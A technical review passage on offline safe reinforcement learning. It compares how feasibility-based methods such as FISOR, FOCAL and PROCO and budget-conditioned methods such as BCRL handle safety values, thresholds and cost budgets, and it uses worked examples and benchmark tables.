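Zheng and colleagues tested how much the choice of safety value matters by replacing V_h with V_c, the expected total cost. Exact values of either would identify the same feasible states, but a learned V_c is almost never exactly 0, so the feasibility test needs a small threshold.

In the navigation task, a state counted as feasible if its estimated V_c was at most 0.001. The true feasible set, found by simulating maximum braking and a hard turn away from the hazards, served as the reference. V_h recovered this set well, while V_c wrongly marked a large area as infeasible.

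V_c assigns every feasible state 0, its lowest possible value, which is just below the threshold of 0.001. If the estimates for feasible states scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 46% of them exceed the threshold, and those states are wrongly classified as infeasible. The same scatter around a V_h of −1 would change no labels.

Raising the threshold on V_c to 0.02 would cut the mistakes to about 2%. But it would also classify states as feasible when an unavoidable violation has a cost of 1 but is at least 390 steps away, or is imminent but has a cost below 0.02. V_h avoids this trade-off because its values in feasible states can fall below zero, which leaves a margin for error. The sign-preserving discount of El-Hajj and colleagues removes that margin.

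Zheng and colleagues then ran the comparison on eight benchmark tasks:

| Task | Reward with V_h | Reward with V_c | Cost with V_h | Cost with V_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 0.73 | −0.33 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| DroneCircle | 0.48 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| DroneRun | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 5.12 |
| CarCircle | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.16 |
| BallCircle | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| AntCircle | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
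| AntRun | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| BallRun | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Reward fell on every task. On CarRun it dropped from 0.73 to −0.33, below the worst recorded trajectory, while the cost was zero. This is the expected result when a policy treats most states as infeasible and stops performing the task.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the lost reward to the oversized infeasible region. That doesn't explain why the normalized cost rose well above the limit of 1 in DroneRun and CarCircle, which is also hard to reconcile with their view that a smaller feasible set favors safety. The cost may have risen because a wrong "infeasible" label turns a ban on dangerous actions into a mild preference against them, as in the middle row of the ±0.1 example. Another possible reason is that V_c ranks actions poorly when its estimates are noisy. Zheng and colleagues report only one threshold, so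 a better choice might have recovered part of the loss.

### Making the estimates more cautious

Two of the later methods try to prevent the more dangerous error, an infeasible state or unsafe action that passes as feasible.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (FASP) first scores each recorded action by the largest value of γ^t c over a fixed number of later steps, where c is the cost t steps later. With γ = 0.99, a violation with a cost of 1 after 50 steps gives a score of about 0.61. A generative network then produces additional state-action pairs, partly by perturbing recorded ones, and a classifier trained on the scores picks out those that seem unsafe or unlike the data. Training raises the estimated cost of these pairs and lowers their estimated reward. If the dataset contains no swerves, a generated swerve therefore gets a high estimated cost and a low estimated reward, whereas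 an ordinary critic might have rated it the safest option.

The score is also biased, because it reflects what the recorded driver did next, not the best that anyone could have done. A car 12 m from the line gets a positive score if its driver braked too late, even though the state is feasible. The method therefore lowers the risk of classifying infeasible states as feasible partly by classifying more feasible states as infeasible. Its reported results on DSRL are competitive, with an advantage mainly in safety.

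Xue and colleagues deal with data that contain few or no violations. In their example, a supervisor stops a robot whenever it gets close to an obstacle. The last recorded state is safe but infeasible. Without the supervisor, the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle, but the data show no collision.

Their method, PROCO, creates the missing violations in three steps:

1. A language model turns a written description of the safety rule into a cost function that is stricter than the rule. The function must flag every known violation, of which there are at most 100. It must also flag a share of the safe recorded states that falls within a range set by the user. If it fails, the language model gets feedback and tries again.
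2. Several networks learn from the data to predict the next state. PROCO uses them to simulate short trajectories from recorded states, adds noise to the policy's actions, and keeps only the trajectories that contain a violation.
3. The safety critic learns from both recorded and simulated steps. Where the networks disagree about a simulated step, it uses the most dangerous of the predicted next states.

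The stricter rule limits how far ahead the networks must predict. If it flags everything within 3 m of the line, a car 8 m away at 10 m/s that brakes fully reaches the flagged zone after 6 steps of 0.1 seconds, whereas it reaches the line after 12. Xue and colleagues prove a lower bound on the estimated danger of an infeasible state, and the bound weakens as prediction error accumulates over more steps.

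Moving the boundary again misclassifies some feasible states as infeasible. At 10 m/s, it moves from 10 m to 13 m, so the car at 12 m now counts as infeasible even though it could stop 2 m short of the line.

Xue and colleagues report that adding PROCO to existing offline methods improved safety performance by more than 400% when the training data contained no violations. A cost can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure is presumably a ratio of the old cost to the new one, which doesn't show whether the new cost is within the limit.

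### Using the size of the value as well as its sign

FOCAL leaves FISOR's safety values almost unchanged but alters how the policy uses them. FISOR's exponential weights magnify errors in the advantage, and Keswani and colleagues give a formula for the effect when the weights have no cap. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight's standard deviation is 2.9 times its mean at α₁ = 3, FISOR's setting for feasible states, and about 23 times its mean at α₂ = 5, the setting for infeasible states.

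FOCAL's policy is a network that turns a random vector into an action in a single pass. Training moves each reconstructed action towards higher Q_r in feasible states or lower Q_h in infeasible ones, and penalizes its distance from the recorded action. The variance of this update grows only in proportion to the variance of the critic's error. On AntVelocity and DroneCircle, FOCAL stayed below the cost limit during training with this update, but a version with capped exponential weights exceeded it several times.

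However, the analysis takes the choice of objective as given. The sign of V_h still determines the objective, so an estimate of −0.1 instead of +0.1 replaces Q_h with Q_r, as in FISOR.

FOCAL drops recorded steps where the two safety estimates seem to contradict each other because V_h is positive but Q_h is at most 0. The reasoning is that a state must be feasible if the action recorded there is safe. These steps made up less than 5% of the training data on AntVelocity, and dropping them hardly changed the results.

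Such contradictions can also occur without approximation error. In the earlier example, where one of four recorded actions is safe, the expectile makes V_h positive even though the Q_h values are exact. The dropped step is then the only one that would have satisfied the rule. FISOR keeps that step and gives it by far the largest weight, so it chooses the safe action despite the wrong label. FOCAL has to find that action again among its 16 candidates.

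When the policy acts, FOCAL also uses the size of V_h, scaling the random vector by −V_h with a minimum of 0.1 and a maximum of 1. At V_h = −1 the candidates vary as much as in training, and at −0.5 they vary half as much. From −0.1 upwards the scale stays at 0.1, so the candidates stay close to the most typical action and this part of the method doesn't change abruptly at zero.

On CarGoal1, fixed scales of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 gave normalized costs of 1.63, 1.36 and 1.43, while the adaptive scale gave 0.80 at almost the same return. On DroneRun, the fixed scales gave 0.80, 1.26 and 1.33 and the adaptive scale gave 0.58, but its improvement over a scale of 1 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.38 between training runs. Reducing variation alone did not consistently lower costs, perhaps because selecting with the critic helps little when the candidates are similar.

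FOCAL stayed within the cost limit on all 26 evaluation tasks. On Safety-Gymnasium, its average return was 0.47 and FISOR's was 0.33, both at a cost of 0.39. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, FOCAL had a return of 0.54 at a cost of 0.17, and FISOR had a return of 0.39 at a cost of 0.10. Their returns were almost equal on the driving tasks, but FOCAL's cost was 0.70 and FISOR's was 0.25. Several of FOCAL's costs were just under the limit, including 0.94 on a medium road with average traffic.

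These comparisons provide no independent check on FISOR. Keswani and colleagues used its official code, but their scores for it match the published ones to two decimals on all 24 shared tasks. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so the numbers were probably copied. Only the two added tasks are new evidence, and FISOR did poorly on them, with a return of 0.14 on Hopper and a cost of 0.97 on Walker2d, a two-legged runner.

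### Protecting feasible states from exclusion

Wang and Zhang learn a sequence of shrinking sets of states instead of a value. A later round can remove an infeasible state that an earlier round wrongly kept, but it can't restore a feasible state that was wrongly removed. The states that lead to the removed state then lose a safe continuation, so later rounds may remove them too.

The method therefore favours keeping states. If a recorded trajectory stayed safe for at least k steps after a state, that state remains in the k-th set whatever the network predicts. The recording proves that it is possible to stay safe from that state for k steps, but not that it is possible to stay safe forever.

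For all other states, a network estimates what share of the recorded actions leads into the previous set without a violation, and the state stays in the set if this share reaches a minimum, p_min. In the example with one safe action in four, the state stays for any p_min up to 0.25, whereas FISOR's expectile marks it as infeasible. Wang and Zhang also use an expectile weight in training, but they correct for it afterwards, so it doesn't shift the boundary.

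The method provably keeps every state in a supported part of the feasible set and removes every infeasible one in the limit, provided that p_min is larger than the network's greatest overestimate and no larger than the smallest share of supporting actions minus the network's greatest underestimate. If at least 25% of the recorded actions are safe in every state of that part and the network errs by at most 5 percentage points, any p_min above 0.05 and up to 0.20 meets both conditions. If only 5% are safe and the error bound is the same, no value does, so a rare safe manoeuvre remains hard to distinguish from an error.

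A wrong label also affects the policy less. Wang and Zhang train the policy to imitate trajectories with high return and low cost, so the label never changes what it learns. When the policy proposes an action, two networks estimate the probability that the action leads safely into the learned set. If the lower estimate is under a threshold, a fallback picks another candidate action based on its estimated cost. An error near the boundary can still replace a good action or let a bad one through, but it can't train the policy to ignore reward.

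Their method met the average cost limit on all 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks and had the lowest average cost of the methods they compared. On both suites, their average costs for FISOR were about three times as high as the published ones, so the published scores may understate how often a wrong label leads to a violation.

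## Does the split remove the need for a cost budget?

A user who wants no collisions has no obvious number to set as the cost budget. A budget of 10 violating steps allows violations in 1% of a 1,000-step episode but in 5% of a 200-step one. If the budget applies to discounted cost, the user also has to convert it, because at γ = 0.99, violations in 1% of steps forever give a discounted total of only 1. Ganai and colleagues object that the budget often needs a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment, and that users usually set it above zero, which permits some violation. Zheng and colleagues add that the budget that produces the safest policy may vary between tasks.

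The split objective also has a threshold, but it comes from the safety rule. Because h is positive exactly when the agent breaks the rule, V_h* ≤ 0 means the same thing for a car as for a drone, regardless of episode length.

A budget of zero would express the same requirement, but it is harder to learn from. Total cost is never negative, so any overestimate of a perfectly safe policy's cost looks like a violation. If the network overestimates that cost by 0.05 on average and the step size is 0.001, the multiplier rises by 50 over a million updates, whereas with a budget of 1 it would fall. If the policy's true safety value is −1, the same error gives an estimate of −0.95, and the multiplier still falls.

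Two experiments described earlier support this argument. When Ganai and colleagues removed the feasibility estimate from RESPO and constrained total cost to zero, violations stayed low but the policy earned almost no reward. When Zheng and colleagues replaced V_h with total cost, reward fell on all eight tasks. But the RESPO result has a second possible cause. Without the feasibility estimate, the constraint also requires zero cost in states where no policy can achieve it, so the multiplier would rise there even with perfect estimates.

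A zero budget is unreliable, but it can sometimes work with a good enough policy network. In the CarGoal comparison by Li and colleagues, a diffusion policy with a multiplier and a budget of zero did almost as well as their split method.

### When a stricter limit makes things worse

Zheng and colleagues trained several budget-based methods with three different cost budgets in three environments. Most of the methods were highly sensitive to the budget, and in some cases a smaller budget led to a higher final cost. FISOR, which has no budget, achieved better results with one group of settings.

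A lower budget is supposed to change what the policy does, so sensitivity alone is not a defect. But lowering the budget sometimes raised the cost. Tightening the budget is the natural response to an unsafe policy, and in those cases it would have made the policy less safe.

One possible explanation is that a strict budget can be unattainable with the recorded actions. Suppose the safest behavior in the data has an expected cost of 3. With a budget of 5, the multiplier can settle at a moderate value. With a budget of 1, it keeps rising until the policy follows the cost estimate almost exclusively. The policy then favors the actions with the lowest estimated cost, which may be unrecorded actions whose cost the network has badly underestimated. Zheng and colleagues warn that such errors can also spread between the value estimates, the policy and the multiplier, as in RCRL.

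The comparison is stronger evidence against budgets than for FISOR. FISOR has no budget, so changing the cost limit could not affect its results. A fairer test would have varied FISOR's own settings in the same three environments.

### The settings that remain

The user of a split method still chooses several numbers that affect how cautious the policy is. All but the last two rows of the table are FISOR's settings for its benchmark tasks:

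| Setting | Value | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Expectile τ | 0.9 | Bolder: more states count as feasible, and reward estimates become more optimistic |
| Candidate actions N | 16 | More cautious: the agent takes the safest of more candidates |
| Temperature α₁ | 3 | Bolder: reward has more influence on the choice among permitted actions |
| Temperature α₂ | 5 | More cautious in infeasible states |
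| Discount γ | 0.99 | More cautious: distant violations have more influence |
| Violation label M | 25 | More cautious: fewer states count as feasible |
| Multiplier cap λ_max | RCRL only | More cautious in infeasible states |
| Margin added to h | user's choice | More cautious: the boundary moves further from the hazard |

The choice of expectile τ can determine which objective applies to a state. In the earlier example with four recorded manoeuvres at 12 m, the Q_h values were −2, 0, 2 and 4, and V_h was −1 at τ = 0.9. V_h rises to 0 at τ = 0.75 and to +0.2 at τ = 0.7. At τ = 0.7, the state therefore counts as infeasible and the policy ignores reward there, although one of the four drivers stopped with 2 m to spare. FISOR uses the same τ for its reward values, so changing it also changes how optimistically the method estimates future reward.

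The number of candidates, N, has a similarly strong effect. In that example, FISOR's diffusion policy holds its speed for one step about 95% of the time and otherwise brakes at once. Braking has the lower Q_h, so the car holds its speed only if all N candidates do. This happens 95% of the time with one candidate, 82% with four, 46% with 16 and 4% with 64. The user can change N without retraining, so it is a convenient way to adjust caution.

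Even the zero of h is partly a choice. If the designer wants the car to stop at least 1 m before the line, h becomes 1 − d, and the boundary at 10 m/s moves from 10 m to 11 m. Zheng and colleagues classify a limit of c ≤ w at every step as a soft constraint because it allows some violation. But when cost is the positive part of h, subtracting w from h turns this limit into a hard constraint with a different zero, so how strict a hard constraint is depends on how h is defined.

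### Has the tuning gone or moved?

None of these settings is strictly a budget, because they control approximation errors and closeness to the data rather than how much violation is acceptable. A budget of 5 would permit a cost of 5 even if all values were exact. By contrast, γ, τ and λ_max have ideal values of 1, 1 and infinity, and users choose less extreme ones only because training is imperfect. The temperature α₁ affects only the choice among permitted actions, so it could never cause a violation if all values were exact.

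In practice the errors never disappear, so the settings affect how often the agent breaks the rule. These settings also have no units a user can interpret. A user can ask a budget-based method for at most one violating step per ten episodes, even if the method misses that target, but no value of τ expresses the request. FISOR's average cost on CarPush2 was nearly nine per episode, a figure nobody had chosen. Zheng and colleagues also needed a cost limit when they evaluated FISOR, to decide whether its policies were safe enough.

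The FISOR paper acknowledges that the method requires more tuning of settings such as the expectiles and temperatures, but reports that performance isn't sensitive to them. In tests on CarPush1, a larger τ or a smaller N made the policy more aggressive, and the opposite changes made it more conservative, but neither setting had much effect on whether the policy stayed within the cost limit. FISOR used τ = 0.9 and N = 16 on all 26 benchmark tasks.

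CarPush1 is a lenient choice for this test because FISOR's normalized cost there was 0.28, which could more than triple before the policy counted as unsafe. It was also the only one of six car tasks where the policy stayed within the limit when the researchers removed the infeasible half of the objective. On CarGoal1 and CarPush2, the normalized costs were 0.83 and 0.89, so increases of about 20% and 12% would have made the policy unsafe. A sweep on those tasks would better show how precisely a user has to choose τ and N.

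The single setting for 26 tasks is stronger evidence. FISOR met the limit on all of them, including tasks with cars, drones, legged robots and road traffic. But the tasks all come from one benchmark, and the two-valued labels gave h the same scale on every task. On a new task where h is a distance, the designer may need a different α₂, because halving the unit of measurement doubles every value of h, which has the same effect as doubling α₂. The same holds for α₁ and the values of the reward.

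Expectiles can also matter much more in other methods. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, developed an offline method that keeps the cost budget and estimates the lowest achievable cost by expectile regression. They tried three values of the cost expectile on eight tasks. In their notation a value nearer 0 comes closer to the true minimum, so 0.2 is bolder than 0.4. The table shows normalized cost for four of the tasks:

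| Task | Expectile 0.2 | Expectile 0.3 | Expectile 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopperVelocity | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 2.19 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| BallRun | 0.07 | 3.09 | 3.79 |
| DroneRun | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

On DroneRun, a higher expectile made the policy so cautious that its reward fell from 0.58 to −0.01. On BallRun, the same change made a safe policy exceed the limit several times over. None of the three expectiles kept all eight tasks within the limit. Brahmanage and Kumar used manual experiments and an automated search to find different expectiles for different groups of tasks.

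Their method estimates total cost and selects actions differently from FISOR, so FISOR may not be equally sensitive. Still, these results show that a method's robustness to its expectile needs testing on more than one task. The evidence so far suggests that the split replaces a search for the right budget on each task with less tuning, which its designers can do once for a whole benchmark. How well those settings transfer to a different robot or scale of h is largely untested.

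### When the total is the actual rule

A limit on fuel or wear is different because some of each is unavoidable and only the total matters. If every litre of fuel counted as a violation, every state where the car still had to drive would be infeasible, and the policy would ignore reward there.

The solution is to include the remaining budget in the state. Suppose a delivery car has 6 litres of fuel left and needs at least 4 to get home. Let δ be the remaining fuel and let h = −δ, so the car breaks the rule when it has used more than it had. Under the most economical policy, the car arrives with 2 litres left. Fuel only decreases, so the worst h on this path is the last one, and

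$$V_h^* = 4 - 6 = -2 .$$

A detour that uses 2 litres and returns to the same place leaves 4, so V_h* is 0 and the detour is permissible. A 3-litre detour leaves only 3, so V_h* is +1 and the car can no longer get home on its fuel. Since the location is the same in both cases, feasibility depends only on the remaining fuel. Subtracting the budget also allows a non-negative total to become negative, which removes the difficulty that a zero budget creates.

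The user still has to supply the 6 litres, but here they can take the number from the size of the tank. The policy also has to learn what to do at each location for every amount of remaining fuel, which requires more experience or better generalization.

Sauté RL, a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues for agents that learn by acting, already included the budget in the state. Zheng and colleagues adapted it to recorded data the same way they adapted RCRL. Its average normalized costs were 4.42 on Safety-Gymnasium, 5.45 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 3.02 on the driving tasks, all far above the limit. They tuned this version carefully, but it was a makeshift adaptation competing with their own method, so the result is only weak evidence against tracking a budget.

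Many tasks need both hard and soft constraints. A delivery car should never hit anyone, but it may use up some of its brake pads. Ganai and colleagues extend RESPO to several hard and soft constraints, with priority for the hard ones, and test it in environments that have both. Under this priority, if the car can avoid a collision only by braking fully, it should do so even if this exceeds the limit on wear. The user still needs a budget for wear but not for collisions, so the split removes some budgets but not all.

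When outcomes are random, the user may again need to set a tolerance, even for collisions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances and probabilistic constraints can be difficult for FISOR. If every policy has some risk of a collision, the user has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which resembles choosing a budget.

### Reachability with a budget

Brahmanage and Kumar apply reachability to the standard constrained problem, in which a budget limits expected total discounted cost. They start with V_C*(s), the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from s, and Q_C*(s, a), the lowest expected cost after taking action a. With a remaining budget of δ, a state belongs to the *budget-conditioned safety set* if

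$$V_C^*(s) \le \delta ,$$

and an action is permissible if Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ. Every state in the set has at least one permissible action, because the cheapest action has a Q_C* equal to V_C*. The set depends only on costs, so the agent can learn it without a reward signal or a multiplier.

When outcomes are deterministic, the agent updates the budget after each step by

$$\delta' = \frac{\delta - c}{\gamma} .$$

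The division by γ accounts for discounting. At γ = 0.99, an agent with a budget of 10 that incurs a cost of 1 has 9 left. Costs on the next step count for only 99% as much, so its next budget is 9/0.99, or about 9.09. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that an agent that takes only permissible actions always stays within the original budget. They rewrite the update as c = δ − γδ′ and add up the discounted costs. The intermediate budgets cancel, so the total is the initial budget minus a remainder that is never negative. Conversely, any deterministic policy that meets the budget takes only permissible actions, so the restriction does not exclude any of these policies.

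Exact tracking fails when outcomes are random. Ignoring discounting, suppose an action costs 1 and leads with equal probability to a state where the minimum remaining cost is 2 or to one where it is 6. The action's Q_C* is 1 + 4 = 5, so it is permissible with a budget of 5. After the step, the agent has a budget of 4, and if it is in the state that requires 6, it has no permissible action.

Brahmanage and Kumar therefore propose *soft budget-tracking*:

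$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma} .$$

After each step, the agent's new budget is the amount the new state requires plus any surplus it had before the step. With a budget of 5 there was no surplus, so the new budget is 2 or 6. With a budget of 7 the surplus was 2, so the new budget is 4 or 8. Under this rule the agent always has a permissible action, and if it starts with a budget of 7, its expected total cost is at most 1 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 8 = 7.

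They prove that this holds in general, provided that some policy can meet the initial budget. But the budget still limits only the average cost, so in the example half the runs may cost up to 9 although the budget is 7. This is acceptable for average fuel use across a fleet, but not for a vehicle with only 7 litres in its tank.

The update can also be too strict. It gives both outcomes the same 2 spare units. The best policy might instead spend 4 after one outcome, where spending earns a lot of reward, and none after the other, for the same average. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that the restriction can exclude policies that meet the budget. In a small grid world where they could compute the optimum, their method always met the cost constraint. It matched the best reward when movement was deterministic and fell slightly short when movement was random.

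A proposed extension to several budgets requires a state to satisfy each condition separately. This doesn't guarantee that one policy can satisfy them all. Suppose turning left causes 5 units of wear and uses no fuel, turning right uses 5 units of fuel and causes no wear, and the agent has a budget of 2 units for each. The state passes both tests because the lowest achievable wear and the lowest achievable fuel use are both 0. But turning left exceeds the wear budget and turning right exceeds the fuel budget, so no action is permissible.

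### How the agent learns for every budget

The offline method, BCRL, trains in three parts:

1. It learns V_C* and Q_C* from the recorded costs by expectile regression, ignoring reward.
2. It assigns a random budget to each recorded step, drawn uniformly between the action's Q_C* and a maximum, and calculates the budget for the next state.
3. It runs implicit Q-learning on these extended steps and trains a policy that imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that earn more reward.

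If a recorded detour has a Q_C* of 7, it appears in training only with budgets of 7 or more, so the policy has no examples of it to imitate when the remaining budget is 4. Every recorded step can still be used in training, because every action is permissible with a large enough budget. However, the network could behave at a budget of 6.5 as it does at 7, and BCRL adds no separate penalty for this.

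This design should avoid the flaw in FISOR's reward values, which can attract the agent to a reward it is not allowed to collect. In the example with a 10-point reward behind a hazard and a safe 6-point reward, the reward values at the junction include the hazard crossing only if the budget is large enough to allow it. With a small budget, they include only the safe stop, so the agent chooses the 6 points. The policy can also handle different budgets without retraining, which saves the user much of the work of searching for a budget.

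BCRL is less suited to a rule that forbids all violations. With δ = 0, the feasibility test becomes V_C* ≤ 0, and a small overestimate of V_C* again makes a safe state look infeasible. The smallest cost limit in the benchmark tests was 10 per episode, so the tests did not cover this case.

BCRL's implementation also differs from its theory. In a finite episode, the agent recalculates δ from the cost incurred so far and the number of steps left, instead of using soft budget-tracking. With a limit of 20, γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, δ starts at about 2. If the agent has incurred a cost of 15 after 500 steps, δ is about 1. This spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps and makes the agent more careful after a high-cost start. But the proof for random outcomes relies on soft budget-tracking, so it doesn't directly cover the agent that Brahmanage and Kumar tested.

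### Results with adjustable budgets

Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on 38 DSRL tasks, with limits of 20, 40 and 80 on Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 on the other two suites. They compared it with CDT and three newer methods that can also adapt to different budgets. CAPS switches between several policies according to the remaining budget, and CCAC and LSPC use generative models. The averages were:

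| Method | Safety-Gymnasium reward | Safety-Gymnasium cost | Bullet reward | Bullet cost | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41 | 3.18 | 0.54 | 1.07 | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.01 | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

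Of the five methods, only BCRL had an average normalized cost below 1 on every task. Its reward advantage over the other methods that met the limit on average was tiny on the first two suites and large on MetaDrive. But each task's score averages over three limits, so a policy could exceed the strictest one and still pass by staying well below the others.

The comparison with LSPC depends on when training stops. The main results use each method's final policy after a fixed number of steps, whereas the original LSPC experiments used longer training and kept the policy that performed best in tests. With that procedure, LSPC met the limit on 37 of the 38 tasks and slightly exceeded it on the other, with a normalized cost of 1.01. On MetaDrive it then averaged a reward of about 0.72 at a normalized cost of about 0.40, while BCRL had 0.69 and 0.81. These BCRL figures are identical to its final-policy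 results, so its policy may not have been selected the same way. Choosing a policy this way requires a simulator, which an offline user may not have.

These results aren't directly comparable with FISOR's, because the limits are two to eight times as high, but they show why an adjustable budget is useful. On MetaDrive, FISOR had an average reward of 0.36 and a cost of about 1.25 per episode. BCRL's reward was nearly twice as high, but at a limit of 10, its average normalized cost would correspond to about 8 per episode. A user who can tolerate that cost gets much more reward, and FISOR offers no direct way to make this trade.

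Brahmanage and Kumar also trained BCRL on about two years of recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The agent earns 100 points for reaching its destination and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it comes within 555 m of another vessel. Human captains came that close in 30% of the time steps in the test scenarios, which were chosen for heavy traffic. Forbidding it entirely would therefore make many ordinary situations infeasible, and the agent would give up on reaching its destination to stay away from other vessels.

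BCRL reduced the share of close encounters to 26% and reached the destination in 88% of the tests. CAPS had a lower share of close encounters, 23%, but reached the destination in 73% of the tests. LSPC had 17% close encounters and a 23% success rate, while CCAC had 11% close encounters and never arrived. The other ships in the simulator replay recorded routes and don't react to the agent, so the test can't show whether real captains would have given way or been forced into a dangerous turn. The 555 m threshold is also only a rough sign of risk, so a close encounter doesn't mean a collision was imminent. An operator could reasonably limit how often close encounters happen and still impose a separate hard constraint against collisions.
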